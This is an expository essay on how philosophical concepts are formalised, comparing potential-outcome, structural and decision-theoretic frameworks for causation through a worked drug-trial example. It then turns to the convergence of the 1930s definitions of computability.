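# One concept, several formalisations: what rival causal frameworks show about formalising philosophical notions

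## What it is to formalise a concept, and three readings of rival formalisms

To formalise a concept is to replace an everyday notion with a mathematical definition that people can use in calculations or proofs. Mathematicians have done this for computation and probability. Researchers in several fields have separately formalised causation. Statisticians, starting with Jerzy Neyman in 1923, built a theory on potential outcomes. A potential outcome is the value an outcome would take for a given person under a given treatment. The computer scientist Judea Pearl works with structural causal models, which are sets of equations giving each variable as a function of its direct causes and background factors. The statistician Philip Dawid compares probability distributions under different actions, without using potential outcomes or structural causal models. Philosophers have their own definitions,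 many of them of actual causation, the relation between one particular event and another that it caused.

Wang, Richardson and Robins (2026), in *Causal Inference*, describe the leading frameworks as products of different disciplines that are "in many cases translatable into one another". This qualified claim leaves open whether the frameworks express one concept in several notations, formalise several concepts that share a name, or are partial attempts at a concept that nobody has yet analysed fully. Choosing between these readings requires some account of what a formal definition is for.

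### Explication

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap gave the standard account of formalising a concept, most fully in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). He called it explication, which means replacing a vague everyday concept (the explicandum) with an exact one (the explicatum) meant to serve the same purposes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* describes a recent case, the word "planet". In 2006 the International Astronomical Union ruled that a planet must orbit the Sun, be massive enough to be nearly round, and have cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit. This definition excluded Pluto but kept the other eight planets.

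Before defining a word, the person explicating it has to say which use is at issue, since most words have several. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* gives the example of the logician Alfred Tarski, who defined "true" as it applies to sentences, not as it is used in "true friend".

Carnap then judged a proposed definition by four criteria, each a matter of degree. Pinder (2018), in *On Strawson's Critique of Explication as a Method in Philosophy*, applies them to Carnap's own example of replacing "warmer", understood in terms of how things feel, with temperature.

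- **Similarity.** In most cases where one thing feels warmer than another, its temperature is higher. The match can be loose. Zoologists stopped counting whales as fish, against clear everyday usage, because the new classification served biology better.
- **Exactness.** Thermometers give temperature definite rules of use, which sensations never had.
- **Fruitfulness.** The new concept should figure in many general laws or theorems. Temperature appears in the ideal gas law, which links it to pressure and volume.
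- **Simplicity.** This counts last, as a way of choosing among candidates that already do well on the rest.

Carnap judged an explicatum, the more precise concept that replaces a vague one, by how well it serves a purpose. He did not ask whether it is correct, because the original concept is too vague to settle that question. A single vague concept can therefore have a series of explications, each more precise than the one before, or several at once for different purposes.

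Carnap's work on confirmation shows the second possibility. Scientists say that evidence "confirms" a hypothesis, and Carnap found two exact concepts behind the word. Evidence E confirms hypothesis H absolutely if the probability of H given E, written P(H | E), exceeds a fixed threshold. E confirms H incrementally if P(H | E) is greater than P(H), the probability of H without that evidence. For example, a test result that raises the probability of a rare disease from 1 to 10 per cent confirms the disease incrementally but, on any ordinary threshold, not absolutely. The philosopher Carl Hempel had shown that some plausible assumptions about confirmation jointly imply that every statement confirms every other. Carnap traced this absurd result to mixing the two concepts, since some of the assumptions hold for absolute confirmation and others for incremental confirmation.

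### Strawson's objection

P. F. Strawson, a philosopher of ordinary language, objected in 1963 that replacing an everyday concept with a scientific one does not solve a philosophical problem about the everyday concept, but serves only "to change the subject". Pinder reconstructs the argument with a plate that feels warm to Jessica and cold to Luke. Nothing can be both warm and cold, and there seems to be no reason to call just one of them mistaken, so the plate seems to be neither. If we replace warmth with temperature, the puzzle disappears, because a thermometer reading need not match anyone's sensations, and at least one of the two people is wrong about the temperature. But we still do not know where the original reasoning about warmth went wrong, or why it seemed sound. Strawson also argued that definitions close to ordinary usage can help, but only with an explanation of how the new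 concept relates to the old, and he held that the philosophical progress comes from this explanation.

Carnap replied by comparing ordinary language to a pocketknife, which is handy for many jobs, and a scientific language to a microtome, which cuts very thin slices for the microscope. Nobody accuses a bacteriologist who uses a microtome of evading the problem of how to use a pocketknife. Patrick Maher, who defends explication, thinks this reply fails because the bacteriologist's problem was never about the pocketknife, whereas Strawson's philosopher does have a problem about the everyday concept. Maher's better reply is that an exact substitute can teach us about the original. Trying to restate a question exactly often exposes an ambiguity in it, and once we have a proof about the exact concept, we can check whether the same argument works in everyday terms. Pinder grants that such arguments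 can work, but notes that they keep the old concept in use beside the new one, whereas Strawson objected to replacing it outright.

The objection has more force for some users of causal formalisms than for others. A health ministry that wants to know how many lives a vaccine would save is in the bacteriologist's position and can use whichever formalism best answers its question. A court deciding whether a drug caused a particular death starts from the everyday concept, so it needs some reason to think the formal concept matches it.

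### Three kinds of agreement

Two formalisms can agree in how they classify cases. "Triangle with equal sides" and "triangle with equal angles" pick out the same figures in plane geometry, and the rival definitions of computability turned out to pick out the same functions. A more demanding kind of agreement is agreement in inference, where whatever follows from given premises in one formalism also follows, after translation, in the other. The most demanding of the three is sameness of meaning, where accepting either formalism commits us to the same claims about the world.

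Philosophers of physics have studied these relations most closely, though they compare what theories predict rather than how they classify cases. Weatherall (2018) reviews the debate in *Theoretical Equivalence in Physics*. Some philosophers in the first two thirds of the twentieth century held that theories with the same predictions are the same theory. Bohmian mechanics, a version of quantum theory, is a difficult case for this view. It arguably predicts everything the standard theory predicts, but it gives particles definite positions at all times, while in the standard formulation they never have them. Few people regard the two as one theory. In the 1970s Clark Glymour and W. V. Quine therefore proposed a stricter test, which requires that each theory's terms be definable in the other's in a way that translates truths into truths in both directions.

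Even a good translation between two formalisms may not settle whether they mean the same thing. In 1788 Joseph-Louis Lagrange recast Newton's mechanics without starting from forces, and in standard cases the two versions yield the same motions. Weatherall argues that whether Lagrange had a new theory or a new way of writing the old one depends on which claims about the world one takes each version to contain.

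### What a notational variant requires

A notational variant is a formalism that can be translated into another with no loss and no added assumptions. The logician Francis Jeffry Pelletier gives the simple example of two versions of propositional logic, one that takes "not" and "and" as basic and another that takes "not" and "if". In the second version, "p and q" becomes "not (if p then not q)". In the first, "if p then q" becomes "not (p and not q)". Translating a sentence from one version to the other and back gives a sentence logically equivalent to the original.

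Kocurek's *On the Concept of a Notational Variant* shows that the general requirement is harder to state. Kocurek defines a translation as a map from the formulas of one logic to those of another, such that a conclusion follows from premises in the first if and only if the translated conclusion follows from the translated premises in the second. Jeřábek's *The ubiquity of conservative translations* (2011) proved that a very wide range of logics translate into classical propositional logic, and concluded that we learn nothing useful about how two logics are related from the mere existence of a translation. For instance, classical and intuitionistic logic translate into each other, although "p or not p" is not a general law of intuitionistic logic.

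The natural repair is to require the round trip that Pelletier's example passes. Classical and intuitionistic logic fail that test, as they should. But Kocurek proves that propositional and first-order logic pass it, and nobody thinks those are the same logic, since only first-order logic has the words "all" and "some". Kocurek groups logically equivalent formulas and orders the groups by entailment. Both logics produce the same abstract ordering, so one can pair off their formulas. But the pairing follows no usable rule. The translation of "everything is F", for example, bears no regular relation to the translation of "x is F". Kocurek therefore also requires a translation to be schematic, which means that it builds the translation of a complex formula from translations of its parts by a fixed pattern. First-order logic has no schematic translation into propositional logic. Kocurek offers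 this definition as an improvement on earlier tests but allows that there may be no single right one, which would make "notational variant" another vague concept with several possible explications.

Added assumptions matter because the definition of translation uses "if and only if." Suppose a statement S is a theorem of one formalism, while the other leaves it open. Then S follows without premises in the first but not in the second, so the translation fails. Adding S to the weaker formalism as an axiom repairs the translation, but the stronger formalism then matches the weaker one plus S, not the weaker one alone. Someone who doubts S can still accept the weaker formalism and reject the stronger one, which is impossible with Celsius and Fahrenheit.

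Ibeling and Icard, in *Comparing Causal Frameworks* (2023), found that every structural causal model of the usual kind, where the equations have a unique solution, yields a set of potential outcomes, but that only potential outcomes obeying certain principles can come from such a model. One of these principles is composition, which says that forcing a variable to the value it would have had anyway changes nothing else. Lecture notes from Oxford's statistics department, *Frameworks for Statistical Causality*, rank the causal frameworks by how much structure they impose and place Dawid's approach among those that impose the least.

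### Three readings

The first reading is that the causal formalisms differ only in notation. As Pearl puts it, "a theorem in one is a theorem in the other". On this view, researchers choose between equations and potential outcomes as a physicist chooses between Newton's methods and Lagrange's, because one makes a given problem easier. The principles that a translation needs are no obstacle, because people who work with potential outcomes already rely on them. Ibeling and Icard do find that one such principle, composition, is used in that literature, sometimes without being stated. *Notational Variants and Invariance in Linguistics* (2015) compares the variants of a linguistic theory to scales of measurement, where the meaningful part is whatever stays the same when the scale changes. If causation is like that, its content is whatever survives translation, and the rest is notation. If this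 reading is right, there should be a full translation in both directions that uses no premise a competent user of either formalism would reject. One critic whom Ibeling and Icard quote denies that Pearl's comparison meets this standard, because it "builds the limitations of SCM [the structural causal model] into the resulting comparison".

On the second reading, the formalisms capture different concepts, as Carnap's two definitions of confirmation do. Wang and colleagues repeat an example that makes this plausible. Someone offers you $10,000 for predicting a coin flip, and you guess heads and lose. What was the effect of guessing heads instead of tails? If the question is interventional, about what happens when people take one action or the other, the answer is zero, since both guesses win equally often. If it is counterfactual, about what would have happened in this case given that the coin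 landed tails, the answer is $10,000. Both answers are right, and a formalism built for one question need not cover the other. If this reading holds, disagreement will last because people have different purposes. Those who advise on policy will settle on one formalism and those who assign blame on another, and neither group will be mistaken. The economists Heckman and Pinto (2021) already compare causal frameworks partly by purpose, asking which problems justify using a more complex one. Their comparison does not settle whether the concepts differ, though, because two notations for the same concept can also be convenient for different purposes.

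On the third reading, the present formalisms are stages of an unfinished analysis. People first sorted things into warm and cold, then ranked them as warmer or colder, and only later measured temperature. Causation, on this view, is still partway through a similar development. When a formal definition gives an answer that almost everyone rejects, the definition needs repair, and a conflict between two definitions suggests that at least one has left something out. If this reading is right, disagreement should shrink as each new definition keeps its predecessors' successes and handles some of the cases they got wrong. It is less clear what would count as completing the analysis. On the older idea of analysis that Bertrand Russell championed, there is a correct answer to reach. Carnap recognised only better and worse tools for a purpose, so a Carnapian who expects the definitions of causation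 to converge must also expect them to serve fundamentally the same purpose.

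## Three formalisms for causation, worked on one drug trial

Most applied research on causes aims to find out how much a treatment changes an outcome on average. Researchers can do this with any of three frameworks: potential outcomes, structural causal models or the decision-theoretic approach. An invented drug trial shows how.

The trial has 1,000 patients, half of them severely ill and half mildly ill. Doctors give a new drug to 80 per cent of the severe cases and 20 per cent of the mild ones. For each patient, let L be 1 if the illness is severe, A be 1 if the patient takes the drug, and Y be 1 if the patient recovers. Each variable is 0 otherwise.

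| | Severe, drug | Severe, no drug | Mild, drug | Mild, no drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 400 | 100 | 100 | 400 |
| Recoveries | 240 | 40 | 90 | 280 |
| Recovery rate | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

Of the 500 patients who took the drug, 330 recovered, a rate of 0.66. Of the 500 who did not, 320 recovered, a rate of 0.64. The difference of 0.02 makes the drug look almost useless, but the recovery rate was 0.20 higher with the drug among both the severe cases and the mild ones. The raw comparison is misleading because of what statisticians call confounding. Four fifths of the drug-takers were severely ill, compared with one fifth of the others, and severely ill patients recover less often with or without the drug.

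Standardisation, a method that goes back at least to the 1840s, corrects for it by averaging the drug-takers' recovery rates in the two severity groups, weighting each rate by its group's share of all 1,000 patients. This gives 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.75. The same calculation for the patients who did not take the drug gives 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.55, so the difference is 0.20. This arithmetic involves no causal claims, but concluding that 75 per cent of the patients would recover if all of them took the drug requires further assumptions, which look different in each formalism.

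### Potential outcomes

Neyman devised potential outcomes for experiments on plots of land, where each plot has one possible yield for each treatment it might receive. In 1974 the statistician Donald Rubin extended the idea to studies without random assignment, and in 1986 James Robins extended it to treatments that vary over time.

In the drug trial every patient has two potential outcomes. Y(1) is 1 if the patient would recover with the drug, and Y(0) is 1 if the patient would recover without it. In *Causal Inference: What If*, Hernán and Robins (2024) compare potential outcomes to a person's genes, because both are in place before anyone assigns a treatment. The drug's effect on one patient is Y(1) − Y(0). It is 1 for someone who would recover only with the drug, −1 for someone who would recover only without it, and 0 for everyone else.

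The assumption of consistency connects these quantities to the data. It states that a patient's actual outcome equals the potential outcome for the treatment that the patient received, or Y = Y(A). Four patients from the trial might look like this:

| Patient | L | A | Y | Y(1) | Y(0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | ? |
| Ben | 1 | 0 | 0 | ? | 0 |
| Carla | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | ? |
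| Dev | 0 | 0 | 1 | ? | 1 |

Every row has a question mark because nobody can both take the drug and go without it on the same occasion. The statistician Paul Holland called this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Researchers usually can't determine the drug's effect on an individual for this reason, but they can estimate its average effect by using different patients to estimate the average of Y(1) and the average of Y(0). This works because the difference between those two averages equals the average of Y(1) − Y(0).

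Consistency can fail when a treatment has several versions. Wang and colleagues give obesity as the classic example of an ill-defined treatment, because "the effect of obesity on heart disease" does not specify what anyone would do to make a person obese or not. The notation also works only if one patient's recovery does not depend on who else takes the drug. This condition often fails for vaccines against infectious diseases, because vaccinated people protect those around them.

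To fill in the missing averages, one needs a further assumption, called no unmeasured confounding:

Y(a) ⫫ A | L, for a = 0 and a = 1.

The symbol ⫫ means "is independent of", and the bar means "given". Among patients of equal severity, those who took the drug and those who did not would have recovered at the same rate had they all received the same treatment. Investigators can ensure this by assigning treatment at random within each severity group. Hernán and Robins describe a heart-transplant trial that randomly assigns treatment, giving critical patients a 75 per cent chance of a transplant and the rest a 50 per cent chance. Seven of the 13 transplant patients die, against three of the seven others, which makes the operation look harmful. Standardising by condition gives a death rate of 0.5 with or without a transplant, so the operation has no average effect.

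If the doctors in the drug trial used coins weighted at 80 and 20 per cent, the assumption holds by design as well. If they relied on their own judgement and also steered the drug away from frail patients, the assumption would probably fail, and we could not detect the failure from the recorded data on L, A and Y.

With both assumptions in place, the derivation is short. The recovery rate if everyone took the drug is an average over the two severity groups:

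P(Y(1) = 1) = P(Y(1) = 1 | L = 1) × 0.5 + P(Y(1) = 1 | L = 0) × 0.5.

Assuming no unmeasured confounding, the rate of Y(1) = 1 among all severe patients equals the rate among the severe patients who took the drug. By consistency, Y(1) for those who took the drug is their actual outcome, so the rate is 0.6. The same two steps give 0.9 for the mild group, and the overall rate is 0.75. Repeating the argument for Y(0) gives 0.55, so the average effect is 0.20. The argument also requires that each severity group include some patients who took the drug and some who did not, a condition called positivity, which holds in this trial.

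Inverse probability weighting gives the same result and makes the assumption behind it easier to see. Since 80 per cent of the severe patients took the drug, each one who did counts as 1/0.8 = 1.25 severe patients. Only 20 per cent of the mild patients took it, so each one who did counts as five. The 240 recoveries among severe drug-takers become 300 and the 90 among mild ones become 450, which makes 750 recoveries among 1,000 patients, or 0.75 again. The method works only if the patients who took the drug fairly represent the patients of the same severity who did not.

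### Structural causal models and causal graphs

Structural equations come from economics, where Trygve Haavelmo used them in 1943, and Pearl later gave them a general form. For the drug trial, there are three equations:

- L = f_L(U_L)
- A = f_A(L, U_A)
- Y = f_Y(L, A, U_Y)

The U terms stand for unmeasured background factors, such as a patient's immune response or a doctor's habits. To make the model solvable, let each U be a random number between 0 and 1, drawn independently of the others. This assumption of independent errors is stronger than the calculation requires. A patient is severely ill if U_L is below 0.5. A severe patient takes the drug if U_A is below 0.8, and a mild patient takes it if U_A is below 0.2. A patient recovers if U_Y is below the recovery rate for that severity and treatment, for instance below 0.6 for a severe patient on the drug. These equations reproduce every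 frequency in the trial, including the misleading 0.66 and 0.64.

An intervention replaces an equation in the model. To find out what would happen if everyone took the drug, we replace the equation for A with A = 1 and leave the other two unchanged. Half the patients are still severe cases, who recover when U_Y is below 0.6, and the other half recover when U_Y is below 0.9, so the overall recovery rate is 0.75. Setting A = 0 instead gives 0.55, so the drug raises the recovery rate by 0.20.

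Pearl's do-notation distinguishes intervention from observation. P(Y = 1 | A = 1) is the recovery rate among patients who took the drug, which is 0.66. P(Y = 1 | do(A = 1)) is the recovery rate when an intervention gives the drug to everyone, which is 0.75. Potential outcomes can also be defined in this framework. Cinelli, Feller and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges in Statistics*, define Y(1) as the value Y takes when A = 1 replaces the original equation for A.

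The three equations look like an ordinary statistical regression, but Wang and colleagues explain that they also imply that an intervention replacing one equation leaves the others unchanged. Economists call this autonomy. It can fail, for instance if patients who know that a doctor has put them on a new drug take better care of themselves or report their symptoms differently. The equation for Y would then change along with the equation for A, and 0.75 would be the wrong forecast.

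#### Causal graphs

A causal graph shows which variables appear in each equation but leaves out the equations' exact form. It has a point for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. Here the arrows are L → A, L → Y and A → Y. Leaving out an arrow is a stronger assumption than including one, because a missing arrow rules out a direct effect, while an arrow only allows for one. Researchers usually require that following the arrows never leads back to the same variable, and they call such a graph a directed acyclic graph.

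The graph also gives a rule for calculating with probabilities alone. Without intervention, the joint distribution of the three variables is

P(L) × P(A | L) × P(Y | L, A).

An intervention on A removes the arrows into A, because severity no longer influences who takes the drug. In the formula, this means deleting P(A | L) and setting A to the chosen value a, which leaves P(L) × P(Y | L, A = a). Summing over the two values of L gives 0.75 for a = 1 and 0.55 for a = 0. Robins published this formula in 1986, and Pearl and a group led by the philosopher Peter Spirtes later found it independently.

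In larger problems, researchers can use the graph to decide which variables to adjust for. A back-door path is a route between treatment and outcome that begins with an arrow into the treatment, such as A ← L → Y. Such a path can make treatment and outcome vary together even when the treatment has no effect. Researchers using Pearl's back-door criterion adjust for variables that block every such path, but not for anything that the treatment affects.

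The answer depends on that last condition. Suppose the doctors had recorded severity a week after treatment, and the drug had made many patients severely ill. The arrow between L and A would then run from A to L. There would be no back-door path left, so, assuming no hidden common causes, the raw difference of 0.02 would be the drug's true average effect. It would be small because the harm done through L would offset most of the benefit. The 1,000 records could be identical in both cases, so in all three formalisms we need to know how the data arose to tell whether the effect is 0.20 or 0.02.

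### The decision-theoretic approach

*Statistical Causality from a Decision-Theoretic Perspective* (Dawid 2014) begins with someone who has a headache and is deciding whether to take aspirin. This person needs a probability distribution for how long the headache will last under each choice. Whatever loss the person assigns to a long headache, the sensible choice is the one with the lower expected loss. The person doesn't need to compare how the same headache would go with and without aspirin. Similarly, a doctor with a new patient needs only the probability of recovery under each treatment.

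The doctor's difficulty is that the trial data come from a setting in which other doctors chose who got the drug, while the decision is about setting the treatment. Dawid labels these settings with a regime indicator, F, which has three values:

- F = 1 means that someone sets the treatment to "drug".
- F = 0 means that someone sets it to "no drug".
- F = ∅, called the idle regime, means that treatment comes about as it did in the trial.

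F identifies which probability distribution is in use. It is not a random variable, so F = 1 has no probability. There is one outcome variable, Y, with a different distribution in each regime, rather than a pair Y(1), Y(0). Dawid defines the average causal effect as the difference between the two regimes of action, P(Y = 1 | F = 1) − P(Y = 1 | F = 0).

Since the data come only from the idle regime, one needs assumptions that carry probabilities from there to the regimes of action. The simplest candidate is Y ⫫ F | A, which states that people who take the drug recover at the same rate whether they came to it as in the trial or someone set it for them. It would make 0.02 the answer. But it is not believable here, because the drug-takers in the trial were sicker than patients in general. Two weaker conditions are more plausible:

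- L ⫫ F. The share of severe cases is the same in every regime, because severity precedes treatment.
- Y ⫫ F | (L, A). Given a patient's severity and treatment, the chance of recovery does not depend on how the treatment came about.

The derivation of 0.75 now uses only ordinary probability. Begin by splitting recovery under F = 1 by severity:

P(Y = 1 | F = 1) = P(Y = 1 | L = 1, F = 1) × P(L = 1 | F = 1) + P(Y = 1 | L = 0, F = 1) × P(L = 0 | F = 1).

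Under F = 1 every patient takes the drug, so also conditioning on A = 1 doesn't change either recovery probability. We can then use Y ⫫ F | (L, A) to replace F = 1 with F = ∅, which gives the trial's recovery probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9. Because L ⫫ F, each severity group keeps its share of 0.5, so the overall recovery probability under F = 1 is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.75. The same steps for F = 0 give 0.55, so the effect is 0.20.

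Dawid (2020), in *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, offers a possible justification for the second condition. He distinguishes the treatment doctors select for a patient from the treatment the patient gets. In the trial the two are always the same, but we can imagine a patient whom doctors select for the drug but who doesn't get it. Given a natural link between the regimes, the condition holds if, among equally ill patients, knowing which treatment doctors selected would not improve forecasts of recovery under either treatment. If doctors also selected by age, and age affects recovery, the condition fails unless L includes age.

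A user of potential outcomes would justify no unmeasured confounding with nearly the same reasoning, and Dawid matches the two assumptions to each other. Some researchers use a stronger version, in which treatment is jointly independent of the pair (Y(1), Y(0)). Dawid finds no match for this version because his approach contains no such pair. The calculation of 0.20 does not need the stronger version.

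### Interventional and counterfactual questions

The figure 0.20 is the answer to an interventional question, not to a counterfactual one about a patient whose outcome is already known. *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (Dawid and Musio, 2021) illustrates the difference with a lawsuit in which more than three thousand women claimed that Lipitor, Pfizer's cholesterol drug, had given them diabetes. The women had to show both that Lipitor can cause diabetes and that it had caused theirs. The court ruled for Pfizer. It left open whether the highest dose could cause diabetes, but held that neither woman in the two test cases it examined could establish that Lipitor had caused hers.

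A woman deciding whether to take Lipitor needs to know how likely diabetes is with the drug and without it. A woman who took it and became diabetic already knows what happened, and wants to know whether she would have stayed healthy without the drug.

Ana, from the table of four patients, was severely ill, took the drug and recovered. We can use a structural causal model to work out whether she would have recovered without it. We use her actual outcome to narrow down her background factors, replace the equation for A, and solve the model again. Since Ana recovered, her U_Y must lie below 0.6. Without the drug she would recover only if it lay below 0.4, which covers two thirds of that range, so the probability that she needed the drug is one third.

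But other equations fit the trial equally well. Suppose that, without the drug, patients recover at high values of U_Y instead of low ones, with severe patients recovering above 0.6 and mild patients above 0.3. Their recovery rates without the drug are still 0.4 and 0.7, and the two interventions still give 0.75 and 0.55. But Ana, whose U_Y is below 0.6, would not have recovered without the drug, so the probability that she needed it rises from one third to one.

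The two models also differ on harm. Under the original equations, the drug would not prevent any patient's recovery. Under the altered ones, it would prevent recovery in a quarter of all patients (40 per cent of the severe cases and 10 per cent of the mild ones). A larger trial could not show which model is right, because it would still reveal only one potential outcome per patient. Dawid reaches the same result in the aspirin example, where the correlation between the two potential outcomes changes how much individual effects vary but nothing that anyone could observe.

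Potential-outcome notation can express Ana's question exactly, as P(Y(0) = 0 | A = 1, Y = 1, L = 1), although the trial only narrows the answer to between one third and one. The decision-theoretic approach cannot express it, because Y has no second version to compare with the first. A causal graph with do-notation but no equations cannot express it either. Dawid and Musio accept this limit. They argue that predicting the effects of an action does not require counterfactuals, but that answering questions like Ana's does.

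The effect of treatment on the treated is the drug's average effect among the patients who took it. Wang and colleagues class it as counterfactual, because it involves how those patients would have fared untreated, and they note that the do-notation cannot express it. But Dawid derives it from the regimes. Under the trial's own practice, 65 per cent of all patients recover, against 55 per cent when nobody takes the drug. Only the half who took the drug can account for the rise, so the average effect among them is (0.65 − 0.55) / 0.5 = 0.20. The formula requires a variable like L that meets the two independence conditions, but it does not require a pair of potential outcomes.

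Users of the three formalisms have no reason to disagree about the average effect in the trial. Their disputes are about questions like Ana's and the assumptions people make to answer them.

| Formalism | What it takes as primitive | Assumptions behind 0.20, besides positivity | Interventional questions | Counterfactual questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potential outcomes | Y(1) and Y(0) for each patient | Consistency; no unmeasured confounding given L | Yes | Yes |
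| Structural causal models | An equation for each variable, and a distribution for the background factors | Replacing A's equation leaves the others unchanged; independent errors (more than the result needs) | Yes | Yes |
| Decision-theoretic approach | A probability distribution for each regime | L ⫫ F; Y ⫫ F \| (L, A) | Yes | No, though it can express the effect on the treated |

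## Computability: several definitions, one class of functions

All three causal formalisms give 0.20 as the drug's average effect. Logicians have argued since the 1930s about how much such agreement proves. In that decade, several of them separately defined what makes a function computable, then found that their definitions covered exactly the same functions.

Each definition of computability was an attempt to make the idea of an effective method exact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) lists four conditions for a method to be effective: it consists of finitely many exact instructions, it reaches its result in finitely many steps, a person could carry it out with pencil and paper, and doing so takes no insight or ingenuity. Long multiplication is an example.

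Producing an effective method for a problem shows that one exists, but proving that there is none requires a definition that covers every possible method. Logicians needed such a definition for the Entscheidungsproblem, or decision problem, which was to find an effective method for deciding whether any given formula of first-order logic is provable. In 1928 David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann called this the main problem of mathematical logic. They expected such a method to exist, but in 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently showed that there is none.

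### Four definitions

Church based his definition on a notation for functions that he had introduced as part of a new system of logic. In this notation, λx[x² + 1] names the function that squares a number and adds one. Two of his students, Stephen Kleene and Barkley Rosser, showed that the system was inconsistent, but the notation worked well without it. A function is λ-definable if some formula in this notation yields each of its values through repeated substitution.

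Kleene recalls in *Origins of Recursive Function Theory* (1981) that nobody had guessed how much the notation could express. In 1932 he needed a formula for the predecessor function, which takes each number to the one before it. Church had nearly convinced himself that no such formula existed, but Kleene thought of one at the dentist's office, as Chen recounts in *Varieties of confluence arguments, part 1* (2026). After that, every computable function they tried proved to be λ-definable, and Church began to think that all computable functions were.

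Kurt Gödel, who was visiting Princeton, called this proposal "thoroughly unsatisfactory". Church replied that if Gödel proposed any definition that seemed even partly satisfactory, Church would prove that it covered only λ-definable functions. In lectures in 1934, Gödel presented a definition based on a suggestion by Jacques Herbrand. Under this definition, a function is general recursive if a finite set of equations fixes its values and each value can be derived from those equations by substituting numbers for variables and replacing equals with equals. Church and Kleene then proved that the general recursive functions are exactly the λ-definable ones.

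Turing, working in Cambridge independently of Church, based his definition on an imaginary machine with a finite list of instructions and a tape divided into squares. At each step the machine reads a square, and its current instruction determines whether it writes, erases or moves, and which instruction comes next. When Turing learned of Church's work, he proved that the two definitions were equivalent. Emil Post independently described nearly the same process, in which a worker moves left or right along a row of boxes and can mark the current box, erase its mark, or check whether it is marked.

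The Church-Turing thesis is the claim that a Turing machine can compute every function for which there is an effective method. The converse is easy to show, since a person could follow the machine's instructions by hand. Church presented his version as a definition. Post thought it was a working hypothesis, and objected that calling it a definition "blinds us to the need of its continual verification".

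### How the systems simulate one another

The sum 2 + 2 shows how different the definitions look. Write S for the successor function, which adds one. Two equations then give a recursive definition of addition:

- m + 1 = S(m)
- m + S(n) = S(m + n)

Since 2 is S(1), the second equation gives 2 + 2 = S(2 + 1), and the first turns this into S(S(2)), which is 4.

Church's notation represents a number n as a function that applies another function n times. The numeral for 2 is λfx.f(f(x)), which applies f twice to x. Church defined addition as λmn.n(S, m), where S is the successor function. This starts from m and applies S n times, so 2 + 2 gives S(S(2)).

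A Turing machine can add by joining two groups of strokes. The tape begins with two strokes, a blank square and two more strokes, and the machine starts at the leftmost stroke with instruction 1.

| Instruction | If the square has a stroke | If the square is blank |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Move right, repeat 1 | Write a stroke, move right, go to 2 |
| 2 | Move right, repeat 2 | Move left, go to 3 |
| 3 | Erase it and stop | (does not arise) |

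The machine fills the gap to give five strokes, then erases the last one to leave four. Post's worker could follow the same table.

We can also describe this machine in arithmetic. Number the squares from 0 and give square k the value 2^k. At the start there are strokes in squares 0, 1, 3 and 4, so the tape's number is 1 + 2 + 8 + 16 = 27. Filling square 2 raises the number to 31, and erasing square 4 lowers it to 15, which stands for four strokes in a row. The machine's position and its current instruction are numbers too, so each step is a calculation on three numbers. Recursive equations can express that calculation and the search for the first step at which the machine stops. This method doesn't depend on what the machine computes, so it turns any Turing machine into a recursive definition.

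Kleene showed how to rewrite any recursive definition as a λ-formula. A Turing machine can evaluate any λ-formula by writing it on the tape and carrying out the substitutions one at a time until none remains. Together with what has already been shown, these two recipes mean that a function computable under one definition is computable under all of them.

### Agreement as evidence

Church argued in 1936 that the equivalence of two such different definitions strengthened the case that they captured the informal notion. Kleene's 1952 textbook added Turing's machines and several other systems to the list, and every later attempt at a definition has given the same functions. Turing's student Robin Gandy called this the argument by confluence. The argument is stronger the more the definitions differ. Chen points out that Kleene gave less weight to the equivalence of variants of a single definition,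 such as slightly different versions of λ-definability.

In 1946 Gödel called computability remarkable because it was the first interesting epistemological notion to be given an absolute definition, "one not depending on the formalism chosen". Turing machines and λ-formulas, for example, define the same class of computable functions. Provability, by contrast, can be defined only relative to a system, because a sentence that is unprovable from one set of axioms may be provable from a larger set.

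Agreement alone had not persuaded Gödel, however. His first verdict on Church's proposal is little evidence about confluence, because there was not yet a second definition for λ-definability to agree with. But he seems to have remained unconvinced even after Church and Kleene proved that λ-definability was equivalent to his own definition, and to have accepted the thesis only once he saw Turing's paper. This was reasonable, because he doubted that his own definition covered every kind of recursion. A proof that Church's definition covers the same functions could not remove that doubt, since two equivalent definitions can both be wrong.

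Chen (2024), in *Confluence and Classification*, compares this episode with the case for atoms. Different ways of calculating atomic weights agreed by 1860, but the debate about whether atoms were real continued until Jean Perrin's experiments on Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny grains in a fluid. Perrin also reported 13 ways of measuring Avogadro's number that gave similar values. Chen argues that such agreement became far more convincing once there was direct evidence of what the methods were measuring, and that Turing's paper made the agreement among definitions of computability more convincing in the same way.

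Definitions can also agree even when no single concept underlies them. Mathematicians have defined a random infinite sequence of 0s and 1s in terms of probability, betting strategies and incompressibility, and the best-known versions of these definitions pick out the same sequences. Some researchers therefore proposed a counterpart of the Church-Turing thesis for randomness. But Christopher Porter, whose work Chen discusses, observes that other reasonable definitions pick out different sequences, and that some of these have their own groups of equivalent definitions. He concludes that several definitions each clarify part of the idea of randomness. Computability has only one such group, so the agreement among its definitions is much better evidence that they capture a single concept.

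### Turing's analysis of the human calculator

In his 1936 paper, Turing argued from what a human computer can do at each step of a calculation. A "computer" was then someone who did calculations for a living.

- The person writes symbols in squares on paper, choosing from a finite stock. With infinitely many symbols, some would be too alike to tell apart.
- The person can take in only a limited number of squares at once, and can shift attention only a limited distance at a time.
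- What the person does next depends only on the symbols in view and on the person's state of mind, and only finitely many states of mind matter.
- Every operation breaks down into simple ones that change at most one symbol.

A Turing machine can do the same work by scanning several squares one after another instead of all at once, making a long jump as a series of short ones, and using numbered instructions in place of states of mind. So if Turing's list is right, a Turing machine can do any calculation that a person can do by following rules.

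Turing argued that there was no need to mention states of mind, in reply to the objection that they are much richer than numbered instructions. The person could write a note after each step saying how to carry on, and the note and the symbols on the page would then determine the rest of the calculation.

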